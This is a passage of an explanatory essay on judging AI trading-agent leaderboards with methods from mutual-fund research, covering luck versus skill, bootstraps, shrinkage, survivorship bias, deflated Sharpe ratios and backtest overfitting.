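After subtracting market returns, a tester has an alpha and a t-statistic for each agent. But a leaderboard contains many agents, and its readers look at the top. If 200 agents have no skill and their results are independent, about five will still have a t-statistic above 1.96, and the highest will typically be about 2.7.

Researchers who study mutual funds have asked whether the top managers repeat their success, whether any manager has skill, how many do, and how much skill a given result implies. Each question has its own method, and some of the methods are of little use when only a few candidates are compared.

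### Do the winners win again?

The obvious check is whether the winners of one period also win the next. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) applied this check to 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one third that had closed by the end. Every January 1, Carhart ranked the funds by their return over the previous year, divided them into ten equal groups and tracked each group's average return for the next twelve months. A fund that closed during the year was included in its group's average until it closed.

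The top group of funds led the bottom group by 24 percentage points in the ranking year and by about 8 points in the year after. Carhart could account for most of the 8 points without assuming skill. Exposure to small companies, value shares and momentum explained 4.6 points, with momentum mattering most, while fees explained 0.7 and trading costs about 1. Funds at the top of the ranking tended to own shares that had just risen a lot, and such shares usually kept rising for some months. Most of these funds' managers weren't following a momentum strategy and just happened to own those shares. Nearly all of the remaining 1.7 points came from the worst group, which went on doing badly. Between the best group and the second worst, only 0.1 points remained unexplained.

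More than 80% of the funds in the best group dropped out of it each year, compared with the 90% expected by chance. After the first year, the groups' returns had mostly converged, except for those of the worst group. Choi and Zhao, in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's results for the original years but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018.

A tester can apply the same procedure to two seasons of a leaderboard, as long as the model versions stay the same and agents that drop out remain in the comparison. The ranking should use alpha, so that a lasting style isn't mistaken for lasting skill. Alpha can still mislead because, as Carhart points out, the ranking and the later score are based on the same factors, so any style those factors miss distorts both.

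Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, object that testing whether winners win again may miss skill that exists, because a ranking based on a short record is mostly noise. Suppose agents' true alphas have a standard deviation of 1.25% a year, which is Fama and French's estimate for funds, and one year of trading measures alpha with a standard error of 7.2%, as in Wang's benchmark. Skill then accounts for 1.25² / (1.25² + 7.2²), or 2.9%, of the variance in measured alphas. The agents ranked in the top tenth in the first year would lead those in the bottom tenth by about 26 percentage points that year and by 0.75 the next. A tester would need some 9,000 independent agents to detect such a weak link between the two years' results.

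A lack of persistence in an AI trading league is therefore almost no evidence against skill. The test is much better at detecting skill when skill accounts for more of the differences in score. In Business Arena, the simulated export business, a single run had a reliability of 0.626, which is also the correlation to expect between two runs of the same models. About 18 models are enough to detect a correlation of that size.

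### Simulating a leaderboard without skill

Fama and French preferred to use each fund's whole record and test whether the results were more spread out than luck could make them. They estimated the alpha of each of 3,156 American funds from January 1984 to September 2006, then subtracted it from each of that fund's monthly returns. The adjusted returns rose and fell as before, but every fund's alpha was now exactly zero.

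They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the sample, allowing repeats, and estimated every fund's t-statistic again from this resampled history. They did this 10,000 times. The result is a null model of the whole fund industry, in which the funds and their volatility are the same but no fund has skill.

In his *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, the economist John Cochrane explains why this works. If one manager earns exactly 5% in every period and another loses exactly 5%, subtracting each manager's average leaves no variation to shuffle. Every simulated alpha is then zero, so the real gap between the managers can't be luck. Ordinary managers' returns vary over time, and how much they vary determines how far apart luck alone could push their averages.

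These are the t-statistics that Fama and French found at selected points in the ranking:

| Percentile | Simulated, no skill | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, funds at the 90th percentile did worse than funds at the same percentile in a simulation where every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Yet funds around that point had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample. Fama and French conclude that most of them were lucky and that their true alpha was negative. Only the top 3% or so matched the simulation.

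Before fees, the real results are more spread out than the simulated ones at both ends, so some managers had skill and others reliably lost money. To estimate how much skill there was, Fama and French ran the simulation again after giving each fund a random true alpha. The simulation matched the real spread best when the true alphas had a standard deviation of 1.25% a year, and it fitted poorly outside the range of 0.75% to 1.75%. At 1.25%, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year, and about one in forty has more than 2.5%.

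For a leaderboard, the procedure is:

1. Estimate each agent's alpha and t-statistic from its daily returns, after averaging the runs that differ only in their seed.
2. Subtract each agent's alpha from all of its daily returns.
3. Draw days at random, with repeats, until the simulated season is as long as the real one. Use the same days for every agent and for the market.
4. Estimate all the t-statistics again and write down the highest.
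5. Repeat this 10,000 times, and count how often the simulated winner does at least as well as the real one.

If that happens in fewer than 5% of the simulated seasons, luck is a poor explanation for the winner's result. As in a comparison of two agents, shuffling blocks of consecutive days is safer than shuffling single days. The shuffling also ignores changes in an agent's exposure to the market. Fama and French acknowledge this weakness even for funds, and it is more serious for AI agents, some of which moved most of their money out of shares within weeks in 2020.

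### When agents move together

Using the same days for every agent can decide the result. In 2006 Robert Kosowski, Allan Timmermann, Russ Wermers and Halbert White published a bootstrap that shuffled each fund separately. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference. In a simulated history, Kosowski and colleagues might give one fund its result from month 37 and another fund its result from month 92, while Fama and French would give both funds their results from month 37.

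Kosowski and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion. Of 1,788 funds, they expected nine to achieve an alpha of 10% a year over five years by luck, but found 29. In their test, the fund at the 95th percentile beat its simulated counterpart more than 99% of the time. Fama and French repeated the test for the same years but drew whole months for all funds together, and the figure fell to 82%. It fell to 68% when they also included funds with short records. Blake and colleagues applied both bootstraps to British funds from 1998 to 2008. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck when they shuffled each fund separately, and all managers failed when they drew whole months together.

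Suppose, for example, that 200 agents have no skill, but their t-statistics have a correlation of 0.5 because they tend to buy the same things. The average number above 1.96 is still five. In a typical season at most one agent exceeds 1.96, but in about one season in 20, roughly 26 or more do. A tester who shuffled the agents separately would expect between one and nine winners, and would wrongly take 26 as overwhelming evidence of skill.

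Correlation can also produce too few winners. In Wang's 91 trading runs, every t-statistic was between -1.79 and 1.79. If the runs had been independent, luck alone should have put four or five of them beyond 1.96 in either direction, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1%. But the runs came from six models in three periods, so finding none is much less surprising. Standard errors that were somewhat too large would also make large t-statistics rarer.

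The uncertainty of an average across AI agents depends on how closely their returns move together. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the parts of two funds' returns that the factors didn't explain. Even that makes the average of 200 funds about as uncertain as the average of 12 independent ones.

The figure for AI agents is probably much higher. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily buy or sell calls on 24 large American shares from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. The models did not see one another's answers. When all three gave a call on the same share, all three calls were "buy" about 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. A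 majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a vote among three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

Zhang's 0.96 overstates the problem for a tester who has already subtracted market returns. Models that output "buy" nearly every time are right or wrong together depending on whether shares rise or fall, and subtracting market returns removes much of that correlation. The remaining correlation is what matters for a leaderboard, and a tester can calculate it from the agents' daily returns. There is little reason to expect models from different developers to be independent. Zhang cites a comparison of more than 300 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most similar errors, even across companies.

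### Why the two bootstraps disagreed

Fama and French's version had a fault of its own, although drawing whole months seems clearly right. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial funds whose skill they knew. They made these funds from real fund returns by setting every alpha to zero, adding a true alpha to a few randomly chosen funds, and deleting months to imitate short records.

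When no fund had skill, Kosowski and colleagues' method should have wrongly detected it 5% of the time. Harvey and Liu found that it did so 8.5% to 23.2% of the time, depending on which percentile they looked at. Over the full period from 1984 to 2018, it wrongly detected skill about 40% of the time at a significance level that should have produced 10%.

Fama and French's method had the opposite problem of missing real skill. Harvey and Liu gave one fund in 20 a true alpha equal to three quarters of its residual volatility. For an agent with a residual volatility of 7.2%, that would be an exceptionally high alpha of 5.4% a year. With five years of data and a false-alarm level of 10%, the method detected that some funds had skill at most 15% of the time, only slightly more often than if it had ignored the data and declared skill at random 10% of the time.

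The problem came from funds with short records. Fama and French included any fund with at least eight months of returns. Because they drew months from the whole sample, a fund with 23 months of returns could have anywhere from about 11 to 42 months in a simulated history. With 11 months and four factors to estimate, a t-statistic can easily reach 5 or more by chance. Simulated histories with extra months don't offset this, because t-statistics are distributed much the same with 36 months as with 23. The best simulated t-statistics were therefore too high for real funds to beat.

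Harvey and Liu offer two fixes. The simpler one includes only funds with at least 60 months of returns. This raised the test's power from 15% to 22%, but it introduces a bias by leaving out funds that closed early. The other fix keeps every fund with at least 12 months of returns, but drops a fund from a simulated history when its t-statistic is far outside the range its own returns normally produce. This removes about 15 of the 2,876 funds from each simulated history. With either fix, the evidence for skilled managers falls between what the two original papers found.

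They also recommend looking at the extreme top, such as the 99th percentile, even when skill is fairly common. In a simulation where one fund in ten was highly skilled, a test at the 99th percentile detected skill 66% of the time, compared with 37.5% at the 90th percentile, because lucky funds displace skilled ones further down the ranking.

A leaderboard's organizer can avoid the short-record problem by starting and ending all agents on the same days, so that every simulated season contains the same number of days for each agent. If new agents join halfway through, the tester should compare them with the others only from that date on. The low power is harder to avoid. If a bootstrap finds no skill in a 17-day season, that is weak evidence that the agents have none, because such a short season gives the test little chance of detecting it.

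### Estimating how many winners are lucky

A bootstrap can show that at least one agent has skill without showing how many do. Barras and colleagues estimate the number from the agents' p-values. The p-value of an agent without skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whereas a very good or very bad agent usually has a p-value close to 0. Nearly all the agents with high p-values should therefore be without skill, and counting them gives an estimate of the total number without skill.

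Suppose a leaderboard has 200 agents, and 60 of them have p-values above 0.6. About 40% of agents without skill should fall in that range, so the leaderboard should have about 60 / 0.4 = 150 such agents. About 5% of them, or 150 × 0.05 = 7.5, should get a t-statistic above 1.65 by luck. If 11 agents exceed that threshold, about three or four of them are skilled, but the tester can't tell which ones.

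These figures come from an illustration by Barras and colleagues in which 75% of funds have zero alpha, 23% have a negative alpha and 2% are skilled, scaled here to 200 agents. The skilled funds have an average t-statistic of 3. A tester can reduce the share of lucky winners by raising the pass mark, at the price of missing some skilled agents:

| Pass mark for t | Lucky winners | Skilled winners (of 4) | Share of winners who are lucky |
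|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 67% |
| 1.96 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 52% |
| 3.00 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 9% |

The first row shows how a significance level can mislead. Each agent without skill has only a 5% chance of passing, yet two thirds of the agents that pass have no skill, because so many agents without skill were tested.

Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006. They estimated that, after costs, 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% were unskilled and 0.6% were skilled, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. The skilled share had been 14.4% in early 1990. Before fees and other expenses, it was still 9.6% at the end of the period, so many managers could pick shares, but their companies kept the gains. An agent's computing bill reduces its earnings just as fees reduce a fund's returns, so a tester should report the skilled share both before and after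 deducting that bill.

The method's weak point is its assumption that skilled agents have p-values near zero. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) shows that this assumption often fails. When records are short and noisy, a skilled fund can easily have a p-value of 0.7, and the method then counts it among the funds with no skill. In simulations with realistic record lengths, the method misclassified 65% of funds with true alphas of ±2% a year as having zero alpha, and 90% of those with true alphas of ±1%. Barras and colleagues had checked their method with true alphas of more than 3% and 384 months of data for every fund, while the average real fund had about 180 months.

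Adding more funds doesn't help, because it only repeats the same error. Longer records help, but slowly. In one simulation with alphas of 1%, even 200 years of data was not enough. Realistic correlation between funds also made the estimates about five to seven times less precise.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also point to a contradiction in the fund results. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must have positive alpha before expenses. The method finds only about 10%. Barras and colleagues have published a reply, and the two teams disagree about how large the bias is.

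For AI trading agents, the bias would be severe under almost any assumptions. With one year of data and a standard error of 7.2%, an agent with a true alpha of 2% has an expected t-statistic of 0.28. Its p-value is then spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the method would count about 96% of such agents as having no skill. The count of winners would also be less reliable. If the four skilled agents in the example had a true alpha of 3.8% a year, as Barras and colleagues assumed, and only one year of data, about nine of the 200 agents would have a t-statistic above 1.65, and more often than not none of the nine would be skilled.

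An estimate that "75% of agents have no skill" should therefore be worded as "75% of agents have no skill detectable in these data". The method works better for tasks with precise scores, such as a simulated shop that each agent has run 50 times.

### How much to believe a winner

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know how good the winner really is. Statisticians answer this with shrinkage, which pulls each result toward the average according to how noisy it is. Measured alphas vary because of both skill and luck, and if the two are independent, their variances add up:

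variance of measured alphas = variance of true alphas + variance of luck

The share of the total that comes from skill is also the share of an agent's lead that one should believe:

estimated alpha = average + (variance of true alphas / variance of measured alphas) × (measured alpha − average)

If an agent has a measured alpha of 20% after one year, its estimated true alpha is only 0.029 × 20 = 0.6%. The 2.9% is the share calculated for the persistence test, which assumes that true alphas average zero with a spread of 1.25% and that the standard error is 7.2%. The true value could reasonably lie between about −1.8% and 3.0%. The chance that the agent's true alpha is positive rises from 50% before the year to about 68% after it. The agent's own record would count for half of the estimate only after 33 years of data.

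Funds with longer records need less shrinkage. Cochrane's notes compare the standard deviation of real t-statistics across funds, 1.32, with the 1.18 that luck alone produced in the simulation. The difference between their squares implies that skill has a standard deviation of about 0.60 and accounts for roughly 20% of the total variance. The average t-statistic was −0.53 after fees, so a fund with a t-statistic of 2, which looks significant on its own, has an estimated true value of −0.53 + 0.2 × 2.53, or almost exactly zero. Results from a single year are much noisier. According to Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, a study by Cornell of 1,034 similar funds attributed about 92% of the differences in their performance to noise and 8% to skill.

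The result depends heavily on how much true alphas are assumed to vary, and 1.25% comes from human fund managers. The table shows what other values would imply for the agent with 20%, and for Chen and Pu's stock-picking model, whose alpha was about 46% a year with a standard error of about 19%:

| Assumed spread of true alphas | Estimate for the agent with 20% | Estimate for Chen and Pu's model |
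|---|---|---|
| 1.25% a year | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 5% a year | 6.5% | 3% |
| 10% a year | 13% | 10% |

Two people can look at the same record and expect future alphas that differ by a factor of 50. Someone who trusts the fund figures will consider Chen and Pu's result almost entirely luck, while someone who thinks AI agents differ enormously in skill will expect an alpha of about 10% to continue.

True alphas probably vary more among AI agents than among mutual funds. Professional managers have been through years of selection, while anybody can enter a badly written agent. An agent with $10,000 can buy shares in tiny companies without moving their prices, and Fama and French found more good performance among small funds than among those with $250 million or more. Many agents also hold only a few stocks. Skill and luck both affect returns more in a concentrated portfolio, so Fama and French assumed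 a wider spread of true alphas for funds with higher residual volatility, and a tester can do the same for agents.

A wide spread may come mostly from the bottom of the ranking, however. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the worst model lost 78 points through its choice of shares and the best gained 0.2. The standard deviation across models like these would be large only because some of them were terrible, and putting it into the formula would give the winner far too much credit. Fama and French found a smaller imbalance among larger funds, with a spread of about 1.25% a year on the losing side and 0.75% on the winning side. To judge winners, the tester should estimate the spread on the winning side separately. On present evidence, I would not assume much more than a few percent a year for agents that trade large companies' shares.

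A tester can also estimate the spread of true alphas from the leaderboard itself. If 50 agents' measured alphas have a standard deviation of 9 points and each has a standard error of 7.2, the implied standard deviation of true alphas is √(9² − 7.2²) = 5.4 points. With only 50 agents, the 9 has a standard error of about 0.9, so the true spread could be anything from zero to 8 points. Correlation between agents' results is a further complication. If every agent built on one model held the same shares and those shares happened to do well, the model would seem to have skill until the tester tried another period.

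### Six, fifty or a thousand agents

The number of agents limits each method differently. The table assumes that agents are independent and that their records are long enough for the bell curve to apply.

| | 6 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence: smallest correlation between two periods that the test reliably detects | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Bootstrap: t-statistic that the best agent must exceed | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
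| False discoveries: standard error of the estimated share without skill | 50 points | 17 points | 4 points |
| Shrinkage: error in the measured spread of results | 32% | 10% | 2% |

With six agents, as in Alpha Arena, the tester should bootstrap the best result and shrink it using a spread taken from other studies. Six results are too few to estimate how many agents are skilled, and money is better spent on testing over more periods. With 50 agents, the bootstrap is still the main test, but the tester can begin to estimate the spread from the leaderboard and should publish the winner's shrunken alpha for a low and a high value of the spread. With 1,000 agents, all four methods are usable. The bootstrap can then examine the 99th percentile, where one extreme result has less influence, and the estimated number of lucky winners becomes fairly precise, though short records still bias it.

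Accounts that run on the same model are rarely independent, so it helps to group the accounts by model, average each group's results, and test the few models before testing the accounts. If all the accounts on one model did well in the same month, they are evidence of only one good month for that model.

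## Counting failed agents and unreported attempts

All the methods for testing many agents at once start from a list of agents. If the list leaves out agents that failed, or versions that someone tried and discarded, the remaining results usually look better than they should, and bootstrapping the incomplete list can't correct this. Fund researchers learned how large the error can be by looking for funds that had closed.

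### What happens when funds vanish

A fund company usually closes a bad fund eventually, either by merging it into a better one or by selling its holdings and returning the money to investors. A database that lists only open funds then loses the closed fund's whole record, including its bad years. Averaging the returns of the remaining funds produces survivorship bias.

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end. About 3.6% disappeared each year, 2.2% through mergers and 1.0% through liquidation. A few were removed from the database at their managers' request. The funds that disappeared had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year, and leaving them out raised the average alpha by about 1 percentage point a year.

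The error from leaving out closed funds grows with the length of the sample, from 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples to about 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years. It grows because companies usually close a fund only after several bad years. If they closed funds after one bad year, the yearly error would be the same at any length. A sample that covers only 1995 leaves out the funds that closed that year, whose worst years may have come earlier. A sample that runs from 1975 to 1995 also leaves out funds that had a bad 1975 and closed two or three years later, so its average return for 1975 is much too high.

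In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995) measured survivorship bias by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the merger terms to calculate its return. *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2010) gives their later estimates as 0.71 to 0.91 percentage points a year and lists older estimates as low as 0.1.

Removing failed agents can also make luck look like skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown and colleagues, 1992) showed that when a database includes both volatile and calm funds, removing the failures can make past returns seem to predict future ones. Suppose 100 calm agents gain or lose 2% a year and 100 volatile agents gain or lose 20%, all at even odds and without skill. The benchmark removes any agent that loses 20% in a year. After two years, the 100 calm agents and about 25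 volatile ones remain. The remaining volatile agents gained 20% in both years, so they rank above every calm agent in both, and first-year returns seem to predict second-year returns.

Carhart and colleagues found the opposite in real fund data, where leaving out closed funds made persistence look weaker. If funds close after several bad years, one with a bad start stays in the sample only if it recovers, so some of the early losers that remain are later winners. The direction of the error therefore depends on the league's rule for removing agents, and a tester who doesn't know that rule can't correct for the error.

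Funds still close in large numbers. The Investment Company Institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026) counts 461 American mutual funds that merged or liquidated in 2025, against 134 that opened. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) found that 66% of actively managed funds that buy large growth companies closed over the two decades to June 2026, and fewer than 1% beat the average index fund of the same type. Good funds close too, though less often. In S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 23% of stock funds in the worst-ranked quarter closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the best-ranked quarter.

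Both publishers divide by the number of funds at the start of the period, so funds that later closed stay in the count. *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) explains that S&P counts every closed fund as an underperformer, and that over 20 years closed funds make up most of the underperformers among funds holding a broad mix of large American companies. This rule is safe but crude, because a fund that was ahead of the index when its company merged it into another also counts as a failure. The percentages therefore measure how many funds survived and beat the index, not how many of the rest had skill.

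### Agents that die of bad luck

Putting the closed funds back creates a smaller problem, which Linnainmaa calls reverse survivorship bias. Some skilled managers have a run of bad luck, and their funds close before the luck can even out. Their records then end at a low point and understate their skill, while nothing similar ends lucky managers' records at a high point.

A league of 100 agents with no skill shows both errors. Each agent is equally likely to gain or lose 10% each year, and any agent that loses in the first year must leave. Fifty leave with a return of −10%. Of the 50 that continue, 25 gain again and average +10% a year, and 25 lose and average zero.

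| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Average the records of the 50 agents that lasted | +5.0% |
| Average the records of all 100 agents | −2.5% |
| Average the agents active in each year, then average the two years | 0% |

Only the last method gives the right answer. The second gives a failed agent's single bad year as much weight as a surviving agent's two years.

Linnainmaa used a model of how investors lose faith in a manager to estimate this error in 2,599 American funds. The average measured alpha, after subtracting only the market's return, was −0.71% a year, while the estimated average true alpha was about +0.05%. Adjusting for more factors widened the gap slightly, to about 0.85 percentage points. Most managers still had negative alphas after fees. The correction depends on the model being roughly right about why funds close, which nobody can observe directly.

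A tester who wants to know what someone would have earned by backing all the agents equally can average within each period, as in the last row of the table. Judging a particular failed agent is harder, because its short, bad record is weak evidence. An agent that went bankrupt in week two of its only run may have been unlucky, so the natural correction is to shrink its record toward the average, as with a winner's.

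### Where agent results go missing

Agent tests lose failures in more ways than fund databases do.

- A developer retires a model. This is usually less harmful than a fund closure, because the model goes when a newer one arrives and not because it traded badly. It becomes harmful when an operator swaps in a new model after a poor month and starts the record afresh under the same name.
- A run crashes or gets stuck, and someone restarts it. If agents crash more often when they are in trouble, the restarts remove bad results.
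- An agent goes bankrupt, and the organizer averages only the final balances that are above zero. In KellyBench, the football betting test, three of the five models had at least one run that lost everything.
- A company tests ten versions of its agent in private and enters the best. Fund companies do the same with seed money, and at one time they could also add the chosen fund's private record to its public one. Linnainmaa ignores each fund's returns until it has passed $5 million, to avoid most of this flattering early history.
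- Owners publish winners and keep quiet about losers, as with Truth Terminal. Hedge funds, which report to databases only if they want to, present the same difficulty. Liang (2010), in *Hedge Funds The Living and the Dead*, notes that studies based on different databases have found different amounts of survivorship bias.
- The list of assets contains only companies that did well.

Survivorship bias can be larger than any plausible amount of skill. In 2020, an equally weighted portfolio of the 56 companies in Wang's trading benchmark returned 40.1%, while the index returned 17.2%. An agent that picked from those companies at random and stayed fully invested would have beaten the index by about 23 percentage points on average, partly because a list of today's large companies leaves out those that went on to shrink. Equal weighting and the mix of industries also matter. Using the list as it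 stood on the first day of the test, including companies that later failed, removes the bias. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found controls for it in 48 of 80 studies of trading agents.

### Ten runs, three of them ruined

Suppose a tester gives an agent $10,000 in each of ten runs. Seven finish with $14,000, $13,000, $12,500, $12,000, $11,500, $11,000 and $10,000. The other three lose everything.

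The seven surviving runs average $12,000, a gain of 20%, but all ten average $8,400, a loss of 16%. Leaving out the ruined runs therefore makes a losing agent look very good. Even with all ten runs included, the median is $11,250, which still looks like a gain, because a median depends very little on how bad the worst results are.

Restarting ruined runs is worse than dropping them, because it leaves no gap in the table. If the tester replaces each ruined run until ten have survived, the published average will be about $12,000 over ten runs. With a 30% chance of ruin, this takes about 14 starts on average (10 / 0.7), and only the number of starts would reveal the replacements.

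It would be unfair to score a run as zero because the exchange went offline or the company hosting the model had an outage. Before the test, the tester should list the failures that void a run, including only events the agent could not have caused. The tester can then publish two averages, one that leaves out the void runs and one that counts each of them at its last recorded balance. If the two averages lead to different conclusions, the test needs more runs.

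According to *Introducing SharpeBench* (Toca, 2026), SharpeBench, a scoring program that the company General Liquidity released in June 2026, ranks an agent only if it succeeds in every one of its runs. RepliBench requires only one success in ten attempts. Even an agent that succeeds 93% of the time has only a 48% chance of ten successes in a row. An every-run rule is fair only if all agents have the same number of runs, because succeeding in all of three runs is much easier than succeeding in all of ten.

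### How good the best of many tries looks

Discarded versions distort results even when every reported run is complete. If a developer tries 20 prompts and reports the best, the reported Sharpe ratio is the highest of 20 draws, and the highest of 20 draws is good even when none of the prompts has any merit. For N independent trials without skill, it is on average about

expected best = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

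V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

With one year of data, luck gives yearly Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 1, so √V ≈ 1. For 20 trials, the two points on the normal curve are 1.645 and 2.088, and the expected best Sharpe ratio is 0.423 × 1.645 + 0.577 × 2.088 = 1.9. It rises to 2.5 for 100 trials and 3.3 for 1,000. With four years of data, these expected best ratios are half as large.

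An agent that improves its own strategy in a loop can run a hundred trials in an afternoon, and its owner may see only the last one. Gencay points out that an agent's results become less trustworthy the more trials it runs, unless someone counts the attempts.

The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the count. It also allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve, the other source of inflation that López de Prado (2014), in *Deflating the Sharpe Ratio*, set out to remove:

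deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) )

SR is the observed ratio and SR₀ is the expected best ratio among the trials, both measured per return. The number of returns is n. Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

For example, an agent with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3 has a daily ratio of 3 / √252 = 0.189 after one year of 252 daily returns that follow a bell curve. If the agent was the best of 100 trials, SR₀ is 2.53 / √252 = 0.159, and the formula gives Φ(0.46) = 0.68.

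| Trials behind the result | Expected best by luck, per year | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.40 |

The agent and its returns are the same in every row, so a reader who doesn't know the number of trials can't tell whether this record is nearly conclusive or worthless.

The pass mark of 0.95 is stricter than the customary 5% limit on false alarms. With 100 trials and a year of data, the best trial needs a yearly ratio of about 4.2 to pass, which luck would produce in only about one search in 700. A 5% limit would require a ratio of about 3.3. A strategy that scores below 0.95 may still be better than luck can easily explain, so a tester should publish the score as well as the verdict.

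A simulated shop allows a simpler remedy than trading does, because a developer can rerun the shop with new seeds but a trader can't rerun last year's market. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good prompts, runs each five times, and final balances have a standard deviation of $3,000 between runs of the same prompt. Each prompt's average has a standard error of $1,342, so the prompt with the highest average will typically look about $2,100 better than it is. If the developer runs that prompt again with new seeds, the average of the new runs won't have this upward bias.

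### The probability of backtest overfitting

A backtest is overfitted if someone has tuned the strategy to chance patterns in past data. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) measures how often the best strategy in one part of the data is below average in the rest. Calculating it requires the returns of every strategy tried, not only the winner's.

Suppose a developer tries four prompts for a year, with these quarterly returns in percent:

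| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

Prompt A has the best year. The four quarters can be split six ways, with two used to select a prompt and the other two to check it. In the three splits that use the first quarter for selection, A wins and then comes last in the check. In the other three, B wins and then comes second. The winner ends up in the bottom half in three of six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is 50%.

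Real tests use more blocks. Gencay's program divides the record into 16, which gives 12,870 ways to split it in half, and ranks the strategies by Sharpe ratio. For each split it calculates

λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω))

where ω is the winner's relative rank in the other half, from near 0 for the worst to near 1 for the best. The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less, meaning that the winner ranked at or below the middle.

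### An agent whose every attempt is on record

In Gencay's system, a language model builds trading strategies from a fixed menu of tools, such as price momentum or trading volume, none of which uses future data. Every strategy has to go through the same testing program, which records it in a trial ledger, so the count of trials doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The models searched for strategies using data on large American companies from 2017 to 2021, and Gencay then tested the best ones on data from 2022 to 2025.

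| | Strategies tested | Best Sharpe ratio in the search | Deflated Sharpe ratio | PBO | Sharpe ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| Planted cheat | | 34.7 | 1.00 | | 51.5 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy bought shares that had fallen, with trading volume as a second signal. In the search period, it beat holding all the shares, which had a ratio of 1.15. Over the next four years, it gained 4.7%, while holding the shares gained 40.8%. Its PBO had been almost zero because most of the other candidates lost money and it stayed ahead of them. A low PBO shows that a strategy is better than the other candidates, which is not very reassuring if they are bad.

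In another search, on funds covering several kinds of asset, the PBO was 0.80, and the winner did later lose 21%. The two measures detect different failures, so it makes sense to calculate both.

Gencay also repeated a shorter search five times. All five winners made between 26% and 33% in the later years, and none passed deflation. Failing is weak evidence against them, because a real advantage would usually have failed too if it were of modest size. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.65, for example, has an expected t-statistic of only 1.3 after four years. But all five also earned less than holding the shares would have. No discovered strategy survived in any of the experiments, though the models were given only prices and volumes, and both models are well behind the best of late 2026.

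The planted cheat had access to each share's return for the next day. It passed deflation with the highest possible score and did even better in the later years, because it had those returns too. Deflation tests whether luck could explain a result, and luck can't explain a Sharpe ratio of 35, so the controls for look-ahead have to come before deflation.

Gencay's design can't stop an owner from running the whole system ten times and publishing one ledger, because the ledger counts only the attempts made inside the system. SharpeBench relies on trust more openly, because General Liquidity's Python version has the user type in how many variants came before the reported one.

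### What published studies disclose

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked how many researchers report the number of trials they ran. Zhang fixed a list of 91 papers on trading with language models, a coding scheme and five predictions before coding any of the papers. Of the 75 papers that tested trading, 51% deducted no trading costs, and only five accounted for costs, controlled for the model's memory and reported the number of trials.

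Two of the predictions were correct. One was that the median test would cover 12 months or less, and it covered exactly 12. The other was that most papers whose test might overlap the model's training data would do nothing about it, and 50 of 51 did nothing.

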